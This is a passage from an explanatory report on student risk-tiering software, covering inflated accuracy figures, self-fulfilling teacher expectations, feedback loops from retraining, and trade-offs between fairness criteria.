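Accuracy in published forecasts also falls as the number of tiers rises. Meghji et al. (2023), in *Early detection of student degree-level academic performance using educational data mining*, used marks from the first two years to predict the final tier of 291 software engineering students in Pakistan. Their best model was right for 93% of students with two tiers and 85% with four. They also cite a 2007 study by Nghe, Janecek and Haddawy of more than 20,000 students in Vietnam, where accuracy was 94% with two tiers, 86% with three and 73% with four. Part of the drop comes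 from the number of tiers itself, because a random guess is right half the time with two equal tiers and a quarter of the time with four.

### Why published accuracy is often too high

High accuracy means little when an outcome is rare, as with the software that flagged none of the 1,000 students. Meghji et al. raise this concern about a 2022 study by Asad, Arooj and Rehman, which predicted which of 176 students were at risk of failing a course. Its accuracy was 88–95%, but the two groups were unequal in size. Readers cannot judge that figure without knowing how accurate a model would be if it labelled every student as not at risk. Meghji et al. avoided the problem in their own two-tier version, which put 146 students in one tier and 145 in the other.

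Small samples make accuracy figures uncertain. With 291 students, the margin of error on 93% is about 3 percentage points either way. In another study that Meghji et al. describe, Nahar and colleagues (2021) sorted 80 students in Bangladesh into good, medium and bad, with accuracy ranging from 64% to 75% depending on the method. Even if they had tested their models on all 80 students, the margin would have been about 10 points, so the results are weak evidence of which method is best.

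Trying many models and reporting the best one adds to the problem. Meghji et al. tested 36 combinations of six algorithms and six feature sets, and accuracy with four tiers ranged from 69% to 85%. Some of the best combination's lead is probably due to luck with these particular students. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 benchmark data sets, suggests that such luck matters much less in large samples. The gain from picking a lucky random run was close to zero with 5,000 to 10,000 records, but few university departments have that many students.

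A model also looks more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the students it learned from. A flexible model can memorise its training records and then score almost perfectly on them. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers train the model on, for example, nine-tenths of the students, test it on the rest, and repeat this until every student has been tested. Meghji et al. do not state which procedure they used. Their random forest, a type of model that usually gets nearly all its own training records right, placed at most 84% of students correctly when there were four tiers, so they probably used cross-validation.

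The study appears to have used all 291 students to choose the most useful features before any testing. If so, the students in each test group had already helped shape the model. Choosing features this way raised one algorithm's accuracy from 78% to 84% with the same kind of marks. Some of that gain may be real, since dropping irrelevant courses can help a model, but the study cannot show how much.

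The most serious weakness of the 93% figure is that the features and the outcome overlap. At this university the final mark is made up of 10% of the first-year mark, 20% of the second, 30% of the third and 40% of the fourth, so marks from the first two years make up 30% of the result the model predicts. A student who averaged 60% in those years needs about 81% in the last two to finish with 75%, the border between the two tiers, while a student who averaged 85% needs only about 71%.

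Advisers can still use such a forecast, because they have these marks by the end of the second year, but it adds little to what they could work out themselves. For 257 of the 291 students (88%), the model predicted the tier they were already in. A better test of whether early courses predict later learning would leave the first two years out of the final mark.

Leakage of later information into a forecast can inflate its measured accuracy even more. Lê and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding later data to their first-week model. Its AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.97, and adding only later assignments and marks raised it to 0.96. An analyst can make the same error by accident, for example by adding up a student's clicks over the whole course before cutting the data off at day seven. Even without the deliberate leak, accuracy may be slightly overstated in later weeks. The Open University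 data do not include the dates on which students received their marks, so the researchers assumed that each mark was available as soon as the work was submitted.

Some features reveal the outcome. Paz's example is the number of semesters completed, which will be low for anyone who dropped out early. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, the first models scored perfectly in every round of testing. The researchers took this as a warning, because student data are never that tidy, and found variables that leaked the outcome. Without these variables, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of dropouts identified, fell from 1.00 to about 0.94. That is still very high, so a college should want to see the result repeated with a new intake.

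Pun, Olson and Abusaqer (2025), in *Predicting Student Academic Performance Using Machine Learning and Clustering*, removed the total score from 5,000 records before using four models to predict letter grades from A to F. The models were right 19–21% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be, since the five grades were almost equally common. This is strange, because the models still had the marks that supposedly add up to the total. The records came from Kaggle, a website where anyone can post data, and the marks and grades in this file may have no real connection. The study is therefore weak evidence of how predictable real students' grades are.

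### Moving a model to another school or year

A model learns how features related to outcomes at one place and time. Logins, for example, mean little at a college where most lecturers hand out work on paper.

When the failure rate changes, a model's risk scores become wrong even if it ranks students as well as before. Suppose a model is calibrated at a college where 10% of students fail, then used at a second college where 30% fail. If passing students have the same mix of features at both colleges, and so do failing students, the odds of failing are about 3.9 times as high at the second college for students with the same features. A student the model scores at 30% then has a true risk of about 62%, but the second college would not flag her if its cut-off were 50%.

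The same thing can happen from one year to the next at the same school, as it did in the Zambian course when the pandemic began. In England, the government cancelled exams in 2020 and teachers set pupils' grades instead. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that these grades averaged about half a grade higher than in earlier years, but that most relationships between grades and pupils' other characteristics had not changed substantially. A model trained on earlier years would have predicted grades that were too low, though it might still have ranked pupils fairly well.

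Most accuracy figures come from evaluations that do not test for any of this. Even Lê and colleagues, who were strict about dates, split their records at random, so the students in the training and test groups had taken the same courses in the same terms. They list more realistic splits as future work.

*Early Detection of At-Risk Students Using Machine Learning* (2024) describes a small test with new students. The researchers built a model from a few autumn classes, used it the following spring and found that about 10% of its predictions were wrong. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of students who failed. The lecturer also received a list of the students flagged as at risk during the term, and any help those students got may have made correct warnings look like false alarms.

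Few studies seem to have directly tested one tiering model at several institutions. The closest recent evidence is about AI systems that mark assignments. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared several AI models with human markers at three British universities, using the same instructions apart from local details such as the marking criteria. At Cambridge, the best model's ranking of the assignments correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking, within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 found between human markers. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, agreement was close to the bottom of that range or below it. The best model also differed between universities, so each would have needed a local test to identify it.

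A college that buys a tiering product can run a similar check by comparing last year's scores with the students' outcomes, provided it accounts for any help that flagged students received.

### Teachers also make mistakes

These errors would matter less if teachers made more of them without software, and teachers' forecasts are often wrong too. FFT Education Datalab's *prediction accuracy at key stage 4* (2025) compares about a million grades that teachers in England predicted for GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, with the grades those pupils got. In all but four subjects, fewer than half of the predictions were exactly right, and in English literature only 34% were. The average predicted grade was still close to the average result in almost every subject, because the predictions that were too high largely cancelled out those that were too low. FFT Education Datalab adds that exam marking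 also contains errors, so a teacher can judge a pupil's work correctly and still predict the wrong grade.

Teachers do even worse at predicting the best three results at A level, the exams that English pupils take at 18. The lecturers' union UCU (2016) reported that only 16% of university applicants got the points their teachers had predicted, and that most of the others did worse than predicted. *Grade expectations* (2022) instead used models based mainly on GCSE results, which correctly predicted the best three grades of 26–27% of nearly 239,000 pupils who took A levels in 2008. This is higher than the teachers' 16%, but the two figures come from different groups of pupils, and both methods were wrong for most pupils.

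Teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting exact grades. In *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, Kaufmann (2024) reports that two earlier reviews found average correlations of 0.65 and 0.63 between teachers' judgements and test scores. She argues that such reviews underestimated teachers, partly because they did not correct for errors in the tests. The Swiss practice data correspond to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.69. Because the pupils and tests were different, these figures cannot show whether teachers or the software are better, but they give no sign that the software has a large advantage.

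Teachers may judge better when they also have test results. In the Netherlands, teachers had to consider a higher track for pupils whose test scores reached a cut-off. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, compared pupils who scored exactly at the cut-off with pupils who scored one point less. A single point is mostly chance, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The chance to revise their advice led teachers to move up at least 6% of the pupils who could complete the higher track only if they started on it. Teachers also moved up at least 7% of the pupils who would end on the lower track wherever they started. Ichino and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because changing track later harms a pupil less than never getting the chance to complete the higher track.

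A few studies have also compared teachers' and models' predictions for the same students. At a Dutch vocational sports college, nine teachers predicted which of 95 new students would drop out in their first year, and 24 did. In the first weeks, the teachers' combined predictions were slightly better than the models', and the few students the teachers thought most likely to leave did drop out. The teachers had already met the students and noticed who was missing, whereas the models used only records such as earlier grades and intake tests. After ten weeks, when the first college grades were available, the models did at least as well as the teachers. Averaging the teachers' early predictions with the best model's identified more of the dropouts than either alone, but did not improve precision. The group was small and came from a single programme, so results may differ at other colleges.

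## Whether labels change what students achieve

A wrong tier begins as an error in a record, but it does more harm if staff or the student act on it in ways that lower her results, because the tier will then look correct by the end of the year. A label is self-fulfilling if it helps to cause the predicted outcome.

### One mistaken label and what can follow

Two hypothetical students, Maya and Nora, start a course with the same knowledge, habits and circumstances, and each has a 20% chance of failing. A clerk then enters another student's absences in Maya's record, and the software labels her "weak" and Nora "good". If Nora's label has no effect, any later difference between their chances of failing must come from Maya's label.

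| What happens after the label | Maya's chance of failing | Nora's chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on it | 20% | 20% |
| Her teacher gives her easier work and less attention | 30% | 20% |
| An adviser arranges extra teaching | 12% | 20% |

A student's chance of failing is *p*₁ with the label and *p*₀ without it, so the label's effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If the teacher expects less of Maya, the effect is 10 percentage points and the label is self-fulfilling. If the adviser steps in, the effect is −8 points, because the label then lowers the risk of the failure it predicts.

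A forecast can be accurate without affecting the outcome. If a student has a 60% chance of failing whether or not the software labels them as likely to fail, the forecast is accurate and the label has no effect. A forecast can also be partly accurate and partly self-fulfilling. If the label raises a student's chance of failing from 50% to 60%, the forecast was already reasonable and the label made it more accurate.

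Maya's result can't show which of these happened, because one in five students like her fails anyway. Nobody observes both *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the same person. Researchers therefore need groups of students who are alike except for the label, which they form by assigning labels at random or by comparing students just above and just below a cut-off.

Studies of whether labels change achievement need an outcome that the teacher does not control. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, distinguishes a self-fulfilling prophecy from biased judgement. In biased judgement, a teacher who thinks Maya is weak may give her essay a lower mark than she would give the same essay from Nora. Maya's record then fits her label even though she has learned just as much. Such bias seems to be common, because teachers' expectations predict the grades they give more strongly than scores on standardised tests.

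### The argument and its weak points

The case that ability tiers harm students through their teachers has three premises:

1. Staff see the label and believe it.
2. They treat the student differently because of it.
3. The student learns less as a result.

The harm requires all three conditions, so it shrinks quickly if any of them holds only sometimes. If a mistaken label lowers a student's result by 3 marks when her teacher believes it, but only one teacher in three does, the average loss among mislabelled students is 1 mark. Even with an average that small, a few of them can suffer a serious loss.

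A label can also affect achievement without involving the teacher. Students may see it and lower their own ambitions, or software may use the tier to assign them easier work. These effects need evidence separate from the evidence on teachers.

### The 1968 experiment and its critics

The most famous test of the argument used flattering labels. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave an ordinary IQ test to the children at an American elementary school, most of them poor. They called it the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" and told the teachers that it identified children who were about to make rapid intellectual gains. The researchers had in fact picked these "bloomers", a fifth of the pupils, at random, as Raudenbush (1984) recounts in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*. Eight months later the bloomers had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than their schoolmates,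 and 7 points more in reasoning. Their teachers also described them as happier and more curious.

The label was assigned at random, so prior ability could not explain the difference. Critics attacked the measurement instead. The gains came mainly from the first two grades, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that such young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on how willing they are to try. He also pointed out that the teachers, who knew which children were bloomers, gave the final test themselves and could have coached them.

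Some of the scores are hard to believe. Jussim lists five bloomers whose IQs supposedly rose in eight months from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211, and notes that the difference between the groups disappears without them. Removing the biggest gains from only one group would shrink the difference in any experiment, so this does not prove there was no effect. But a result that depends on such scores is a poor basis for school policy.

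Attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) reports that Rosenthal himself tried at another school and found no effect. Over the next decade, about a third of the studies that looked for a self-fulfilling prophecy found one. Critics called the effect unreliable, while supporters replied that chance alone would produce a positive result in only about 5% of studies. That reply is sound if researchers published failures as readily as successes.

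### A label that arrives before the teacher has met the class

Raudenbush combined 18 experiments in which researchers raised teachers' expectations of certain pupils and then measured the pupils' IQs. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than 2 IQ points, but it depended strongly on how long the teachers had already known the class. The table converts his averages into IQ points, using the usual standard deviation of 15.

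| How long teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| One week | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Two weeks | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than two weeks | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

The time teachers had spent with their pupils before receiving the labels accounted for more than half of the variation in results between experiments. Raudenbush argues that teachers reject information that contradicts what they have seen for themselves. In one experiment that introduced the labels months into the school year, 61% of the teachers later said they had not expected the labelled children to improve. Because the labels had not raised most of these teachers' expectations, the experiment could not test whether higher expectations affect what pupils achieve.

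Raudenbush's synthesis also weakens the objection about coaching. In experiments where teachers had known the children for two weeks or less, the effect was 0.34 when testers knew which children had the label and 0.21 when they did not. However, one experiment that randomly assigned informed and uninformed testers found an effect only with the informed ones, and Raudenbush was cautious in his conclusion on this point.

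The timing result has a weakness too, because part of the apparent effect of timing may be an effect of persuasion. Nobody assigned the 18 experiments to an early or a late start, and those that began early often included stronger efforts to convince the teachers. In one of them the principal met each teacher individually to stress the false IQ results, and in another the researchers also falsified past grades and earlier teachers' ratings.

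This pattern is a concern for ability-tier software because schools can show teachers a student's tier before the first lesson, when they have nothing to check it against. A college adviser who knows a new student only as a name on a list of forty is in the same position. Raudenbush's results by age are consistent with this pattern. When teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, effects were clear in grades 1 and 2, nearly absent in grades 3 to 6, and reappeared in grade 7, where pupils had moved to a new school and their teachers had had little contact with the pupils' previous teachers.

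An effect of this size would matter in a school that sorts pupils by test score. Raudenbush calculated from the no-contact experiments that if a school admitted pupils with above-median IQ scores to its academic track, 58% of the children with the favourable label would qualify, compared with 42% of the others.

These figures may not apply directly to software, for two reasons. The experiments tested favourable labels, and Jussim concludes that high expectations help students more reliably than low ones hurt them. The labels were also made up, whereas a tier is usually at least partly accurate, so a teacher who believes it is often better informed than one who ignores it, especially in the first week.

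A school could reduce the risk by waiting two or three weeks to show teachers the tiers, and asking them to write down their own view of each student before they see the tiers. Later tiers might also be more accurate, as the Open University forecasts were by the third week. But students who needed help in the first two weeks would have to get it some other way, and no experiment described here has tested this arrangement with software.

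### Expectations that teachers form for themselves

Experiments that mislead teachers show what a false label can do, but teachers base most of their expectations on students' actual work. Researchers have studied these expectations by recording them early in the year and comparing them with test results at the end, after allowing for earlier achievement, family background and sometimes motivation. Jussim estimates that when a teacher expects one standard deviation less of a student, the student typically scores 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 1.5 to 3 points, which could bring a student who was 3 points above a cut-off down to it.

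Jussim estimates that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and students' later test scores exists because the expectations are accurate, and that self-fulfilling prophecies account for the rest. The self-fulfilling share could be an overestimate, since a teacher may know something relevant that the researchers did not measure, such as a parent's illness.

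Jussim and Harber (2005) similarly concluded in their review of the field, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, that the effects are usually small and may fade rather than build up, but could be powerful for students from stigmatised groups. Jussim mentions that studies have found some of the largest effects among African-American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. Risk models often flag students from these groups.

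The North Carolina study by Hill and Jones gives this last idea little support. It used about 2.5 million reading and mathematics test results from 2007 to 2013. Every year the state asked teachers to place each pupil in one of four levels, effectively tiers, from "insufficient mastery" to "superior mastery". Teachers did this just after the test but before they saw the scores. The tests were multiple choice and teachers did not mark them, so bias in marking could not affect the scores.

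Hill and Jones estimated how optimistic each teacher was from the levels she gave pupils in other years, relative to their characteristics and earlier scores. They then compared the same pupil's scores under more and less optimistic teachers, because comparing pupils in different levels would mostly show that teachers can recognise good pupils. A forecast one level higher raised a pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations, or 1 point on the 15-point scale.

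The optimism of next year's teacher, who cannot influence this year's test, was almost unrelated to this year's scores, which supports the method. The gain from an optimistic teacher was gone a year later unless the pupil had the same teacher again. The gain was about the same for poor and better-off pupils (0.07 in both groups) and no larger for Black pupils (0.06) than for white pupils (0.07).

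These results do not rule out a larger effect of labels on stigmatised students. Hill and Jones measured the benefit of having a generally hopeful teacher, who may encourage the whole class. They did not measure the harm to a child who is placed in a low tier when her classmates are not. Optimistic teachers may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The study does show that moving a teacher's view by one level shifted test scores only a little across the state.

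Software might persuade teachers more than their own hunches do. Jussim argues that diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" strongly shape expectations because they seem scientific, and that this is a problem because many students receive the wrong label. Teachers may give similar weight to a risk score calculated from 70 data points.

### What staff and software do differently

The second premise has fairly good support. Hill and Jones describe four ways teachers can favour students they expect to do well: a warmer atmosphere, more feedback about the work itself, more demanding material, and more chances to answer. A 1985 review by Harris and Rosenthal found that all four were linked to both higher expectations and higher achievement, with the strongest links for the warm atmosphere and the demanding material. This fits the case of a capable student in the bottom tier who is never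 given the harder work.

The early experiments also suggest that changes in teachers' behaviour and in children's IQ occur together. Raudenbush examined five experiments that had recorded teachers' behaviour. In the three that introduced the labels early, teachers treated the named children differently and there was some change in IQ. In the two that introduced them after months of teaching, researchers found neither effect.

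Different treatment can also favour the student with the worse label. In one of those three experiments, which involved children with intellectual disabilities, the children whom the researchers had described as promising lost ground. Raudenbush's source suggested that the counsellors had spent more time with the children who seemed to need it more. An early warning system depends on a low label bringing more attention in this way.

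When software gives feedback, a label can affect what it says about a student's work without first changing a teacher's beliefs. In a 2026 study called *Marked Pedagogies*, Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky gave AI models about 600 essays by middle-school students and asked for feedback. They then submitted the same essays with different descriptions of the writer, such as "driven" or "unmotivated", Fox News reported. Writers described as unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism, according to a passage from the study that Legal Insurrection quotes.

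Students learn what to fix from criticism, so feedback with more praise is not necessarily more helpful. If a writing program receives a student's tier along with her essay, a mistaken "weak" label could leave her with less useful advice without her knowing. The study compared feedback but did not measure whether students wrote worse afterwards, so it supports the second premise but not the third.

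### Whether staff believe a machine

None of the classroom experiments in Raudenbush's synthesis used AI. The closest recent test of how teachers treat AI's mistakes is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. It concerns marks on a single exercise, not ability tiers.

Each teacher saw a student's answers in the teacher's own subject, with a checklist showing which of the five parts were right. All the teachers also saw a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for half of them, which made the 5 harsh, and 2 for the other half, which made it lenient. The researchers also varied at random whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark.

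When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 marks from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.59 if they thought an AI system had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 marks, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference.

The experiment did not test tier labels, but it makes it plausible that staff would leave a mistaken "weak" in place more often if it came from software, because such a label resembles a harsh mark. A tier should be harder to correct than a mark in that no checklist shows the right answer, but easier in that a teacher who has taught a student for a term knows far more about her than the Greek teachers knew about a student from one exercise. The effect was also modest, as teachers removed roughly half of a 3-mark error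 whichever source they believed it had.

It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI marker as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated AI markers as less able than human ones in both situations. In Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou calls this gap between opinion and behaviour the most surprising finding. The teachers gave their opinions after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying the mark they had just chosen.

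The extra deference appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A school's most technically confident staff may therefore not be its best safeguard.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their work on average. If teachers treated algorithmic tiers the same way, both the harm from mistaken tiers and the benefit from correct ones would be smaller.

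Warnings that an algorithm can be wrong may only partly help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a laboratory task in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People working alone misjudged that type 4% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had the AI system's advice and 32% for people who had the advice and a warning about AI errors. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when the error rate was 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who had not. A note on a dashboard saying that tiers can be wrong may therefore have little effect when a teacher reads a student's tier.

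### When students see their own label

Students can react to a label even if their teachers ignore it. Some Wisconsin students have described the state's risk labels as stigmatising, but this does not show that the labels lower achievement. Researchers can measure a label's effect on achievement by comparing students who had almost the same test score but received different labels.

*How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2011) uses the Massachusetts state mathematics test, which sorts students into four groups: Warning (or Failing), Needs Improvement, Proficient and Advanced. If the share of students who later go to college jumps at the cut-off between two groups, the label is the likely cause.

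The researchers studied students from low-income families in urban schools and chose cut-offs that had no official consequences, and colleges did not receive the labels. In tenth grade, barely reaching "Advanced" instead of "Proficient" raised the share of students who went to college within a year of finishing school by 5.1 percentage points. Among students who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college, the share rose by 9.9 points, from about 39% to 49%. Students who already planned to go showed no clear response.

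All of these students also received their exact scores, so the label added no information. Papay and colleagues suggest that a single word is easier to use than a page of figures and carries more emotion. They think at least part of the effect came from the students themselves, since teachers were unlikely to know who was planning to go to college.

The effect did not appear for every label or grade. Being labelled "Proficient" rather than "Needs Improvement" in eighth or tenth grade made no difference to whether students went to college, and neither did being labelled "Advanced" in eighth grade. Eighth-graders who just avoided "Warning", the lowest label, were 2.1 percentage points more likely to go to college, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

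A jump at a cut-off shows only the difference between the effects of two labels, not whether the higher one encouraged students, the lower one discouraged them, or both. To investigate this, Papay and colleagues looked at students' earlier results. Near the bottom cut-off in eighth grade, the label mattered only for students who had previously scored "Needs Improvement" or better, which suggests that a first "Warning" discouraged them. Near the top cut-off, the higher label seemed more likely to have encouraged students. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, but they suggest that a low tier may hurt students most when it is new to them.

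Michigan provides the main evidence on the other side. Brownstein (2023), in *The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes*, applied the same method to about 717,000 eleventh-graders. He examined six outcomes, including whether students enrolled in college and whether they earned a degree, at the top and bottom cut-offs in mathematics and reading, which gives 24 main estimates. Chance alone would make about one of these significant at the usual 5% level. A few results were statistically significant, but almost all of them changed when he used a wider or narrower range of scores around the cut-off. Brownstein concludes that there is no evidence of a large effect.

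*Missed Signals* (Foote, Schulkind and Shapiro, 2015), a study in Colorado, also found no effect on college enrolment. Students whose results on the ACT, a college entrance test, came with a message that they were ready for college were no more likely to enrol than students who narrowly missed getting it.

The Massachusetts and Michigan results can both be right. Only 15% of the Michigan students in the top two mathematics groups were economically disadvantaged, while everyone in the Massachusetts study was from a low-income family. If the label matters mainly to students who have not considered college, a statewide average could hide its effect. This explanation works less well for the Michigan students at the bottom, 42–47% of whom were disadvantaged. The Massachusetts result also comes from one of several cut-offs, and the effect there may be smaller than first estimated.

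Labels seem to have more effect when they suggest a specific next step. Brownstein describes a 2021 study by Avery and Goodman, also in Massachusetts, in which Black and Hispanic students who just reached "Advanced" in tenth-grade mathematics were 2.5 percentage points more likely to take Advanced Placement Calculus, a college-level course. The students learned from the label that they could manage advanced work, and there was an advanced course to choose. A school that wants this benefit could tell suitable students they are ready for the course without assigning anyone to a low tier.

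A low label can raise achievement. In a Danish study by Beuchert, Eriksen and Krægpøth (2020), third-graders whose mathematics scores fell just below the cut-off for a higher label scored 6% of a standard deviation higher in sixth grade than those just above it. The effect was largest at the cut-off between the bottom label, "considerably below average", and the next one up. Parents saw only the label, not the score, so they could not tell whether a child had missed the cut-off by one point or twenty. Parents or teachers may have responded by helping more, though the result does not show who did what.

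Accurate information can also change students' choices in ways that help them. In Mexico City, Bobba and Frisancho (2019) randomly assigned schools to receive a practice entrance exam with results, a practice exam without results, or no practice exam. When students knew their scores, strong students became more likely to choose academic schools and weaker students more likely to choose vocational ones. On-time graduation was 8 percentage points higher in schools that received results than in those that had no practice exam. Some weaker students presumably gave up a more academic plan because of their score, which could be seen as a self-fulfilling label or as good advice. The higher graduation rate suggests it was good advice on average, but it does not show that every student who changed plans was better off.

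### How a retrained model can confirm itself

Colleges and vendors retrain their models as new student results come in. If the labels have changed those results, the model is trained partly on the effects of its own earlier labels.

Suppose a college flags every group of similar students whose predicted risk of failing is 30% or more. One group's true risk is 27% when it isn't flagged, but the first model, trained on a small intake, happens to predict 33%, so the college flags the group. Staff then expect less of these students, which raises their risk by 5 percentage points, and 32% fail. The college retrains the model on the new records, the model predicts 32%, and the college flags the group again, a cycle that will repeat every year.

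If the first estimate had been 26%, the college would not have flagged the group. About 27% would have failed, and the retrained model would still not have flagged them. The same students can therefore be labelled "high risk" or not depending on one early error. In both cases the model is calibrated, because the share who fail matches the prediction, so an evaluator who checked only calibration would approve it either way.

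Retraining does correct larger mistakes. If the group's true risk were 20%, the label would raise it to 25%, and the next model would drop the flag. For a cut-off *t* and a label that adds *e* to the risk, the error lasts only in groups whose true risk *r* satisfies

*t* − *e* ≤ *r* < *t*.

In the example this means groups between 25% and 30%. The evidence on expectations suggests roughly how wide the range could be. Suppose 30% of students fail an exam and marks follow a bell curve. Lowering all the marks by 0.07 standard deviations, the North Carolina figure, would raise the failure rate by about 2 percentage points. Lowering them by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, Jussim's range, would raise it by about 4 to 7 points. Self-confirmation on this scale would keep some borderline students in the wrong tier but would not turn strong students into weak ones.

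Staff may instead react to the score itself, expecting a little less for every extra point of risk. If each point of predicted risk adds *k* points to the true risk, then after each retraining

new score = *r* + *k* × old score,

and the scores settle at *r* / (1 − *k*). With a true risk of 20% and *k* = 0.2, a model that starts with the correct figure moves to 24%, then 24.8%, and settles at 25%. It ends up calibrated and wrong about what would happen without it.

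Helpful labels produce the opposite problem. Suppose 35% of a group would fail without help, and a flag brings tutoring that lowers this to 25%. The retrained model then scores the group below the cut-off and removes the flag. The tutoring stops, 35% fail, and the following year's model flags the group again. Critics made a similar complaint about Nevada's at-risk funding. Near the cut-off, careless retraining therefore tends to remove helpful flags while keeping harmful ones.

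The loop is stronger when teachers award the grades being predicted. Jussim estimates that bias in marking and self-fulfilling prophecies together account for about half of the link between early expectations and later grades. A model that predicts those grades can look accurate partly because teachers who saw the tier marked in line with it. An external exam, marked by someone who has not seen the tier, avoids this marking bias, but the student may still have learned less because of the tier.

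A college that wants to know whether its labels are changing results must at least record whom it flagged, who saw the flag and what they did. It can then compare students just above and below the cut-off, as the Massachusetts researchers did. A better test is to hide the label from teachers for a random share of flagged students while advisers continue to offer all flagged students the same help. However, the college would need about 1,300 flagged students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 27% and 32%. Few colleges flag that many in a year, but a state or a vendor with hundreds of client schools could run the test.

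## Unequal errors between groups of students

Software can make more mistakes, or a different kind of mistake, for some groups of students than for others. In the Ontario example, the software wrongly flagged a capable student partly because she was the first in her family to go to college, and it overlooked a struggling international student because past international students had done well. Anyone checking for fairness has to choose which errors to compare, and that choice can change which group seems to be treated worse.

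### Five ways to compare groups

A college that wants its flags to treat two groups fairly could ask for any of the following.

| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | The share of all students flagged | Students who object to the label itself, or a college that must share out places in proportion |
| Equal false-alarm rates | The share of successful students flagged | Capable students whom a flag would send to easier classes |
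| Equal rates of missed students | The share of failing students not flagged | Struggling students, if a flag brings help |
| Equal precision | The share of flagged students who fail | Advisers, who need a flag to mean the same thing for everyone |
| Calibration within groups | The share who fail among students with the same risk score | Anyone who reads the scores or sets the cut-off |

Equal flag rates is the only criterion here that does not depend on what later happens to the students. This is useful if the college distrusts its own records, for example because some instructors mark one group too harshly. But even software that predicted every outcome correctly would fail this criterion if one group failed more often. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal flag rates better suited to admissions and hiring, where a law or policy may call for equal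 proportions, than to predicting risk.

A system can be calibrated within each group without being equally precise across groups, and vice versa. Suppose a college flags every student with a calibrated risk of 30% or more. If most flagged students in one group have a risk of about 35%, and most in the other about 70%, the flags will be right about twice as often in the second group, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

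### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 students, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second will fail. In both groups, the software flags 60% of the students who will fail, and its precision is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will fail | 100 | 300 |
| Failing students flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Successful students flagged (false alarms) | 40 | 120 |
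| All students flagged | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms as a share of successful students | 40 of 900, or 4.4% | 120 of 700, or 17.1% |

A student who is going to succeed is almost four times as likely to be flagged in group B as in the other group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and failing students are equally likely to be flagged. This happens because group B has three times as many flags, and so three times as many wrong ones, but also has fewer successful students.

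Chouldechova's formula, which rearranges the earlier one for precision, gives the general relationship. If *c* and *f* are again the shares of failing and successful students flagged, and *b* is the base rate,

*f* = *c* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision.

If two groups have the same catch rate (*c*) and precision but different base rates (*b*), their false alarm rates (*f*) must differ, unless the software makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

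A college that insists on equal false-alarm rates has to give up something else. If it lowers group B's rate to 4.4% and keeps precision at 60%, it can catch only 47 of the 300 failing students in that group, or 16%. If it still wants to catch 60% of them, precision in group B has to rise to 85%, which requires better predictions than the college has. It could instead flag more successful students in group A until that group's rate also reaches 17.1%, but this would add 114 false alarms and reduce precision in group A to 28%.

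Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Both sides had correct figures but were applying different criteria. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

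Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores used to flag students. Applied to students, their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for students who will fail, and the same average score in both groups for students who will succeed. All three can hold at once only if the predictions are perfect or both groups fail at the same rate.

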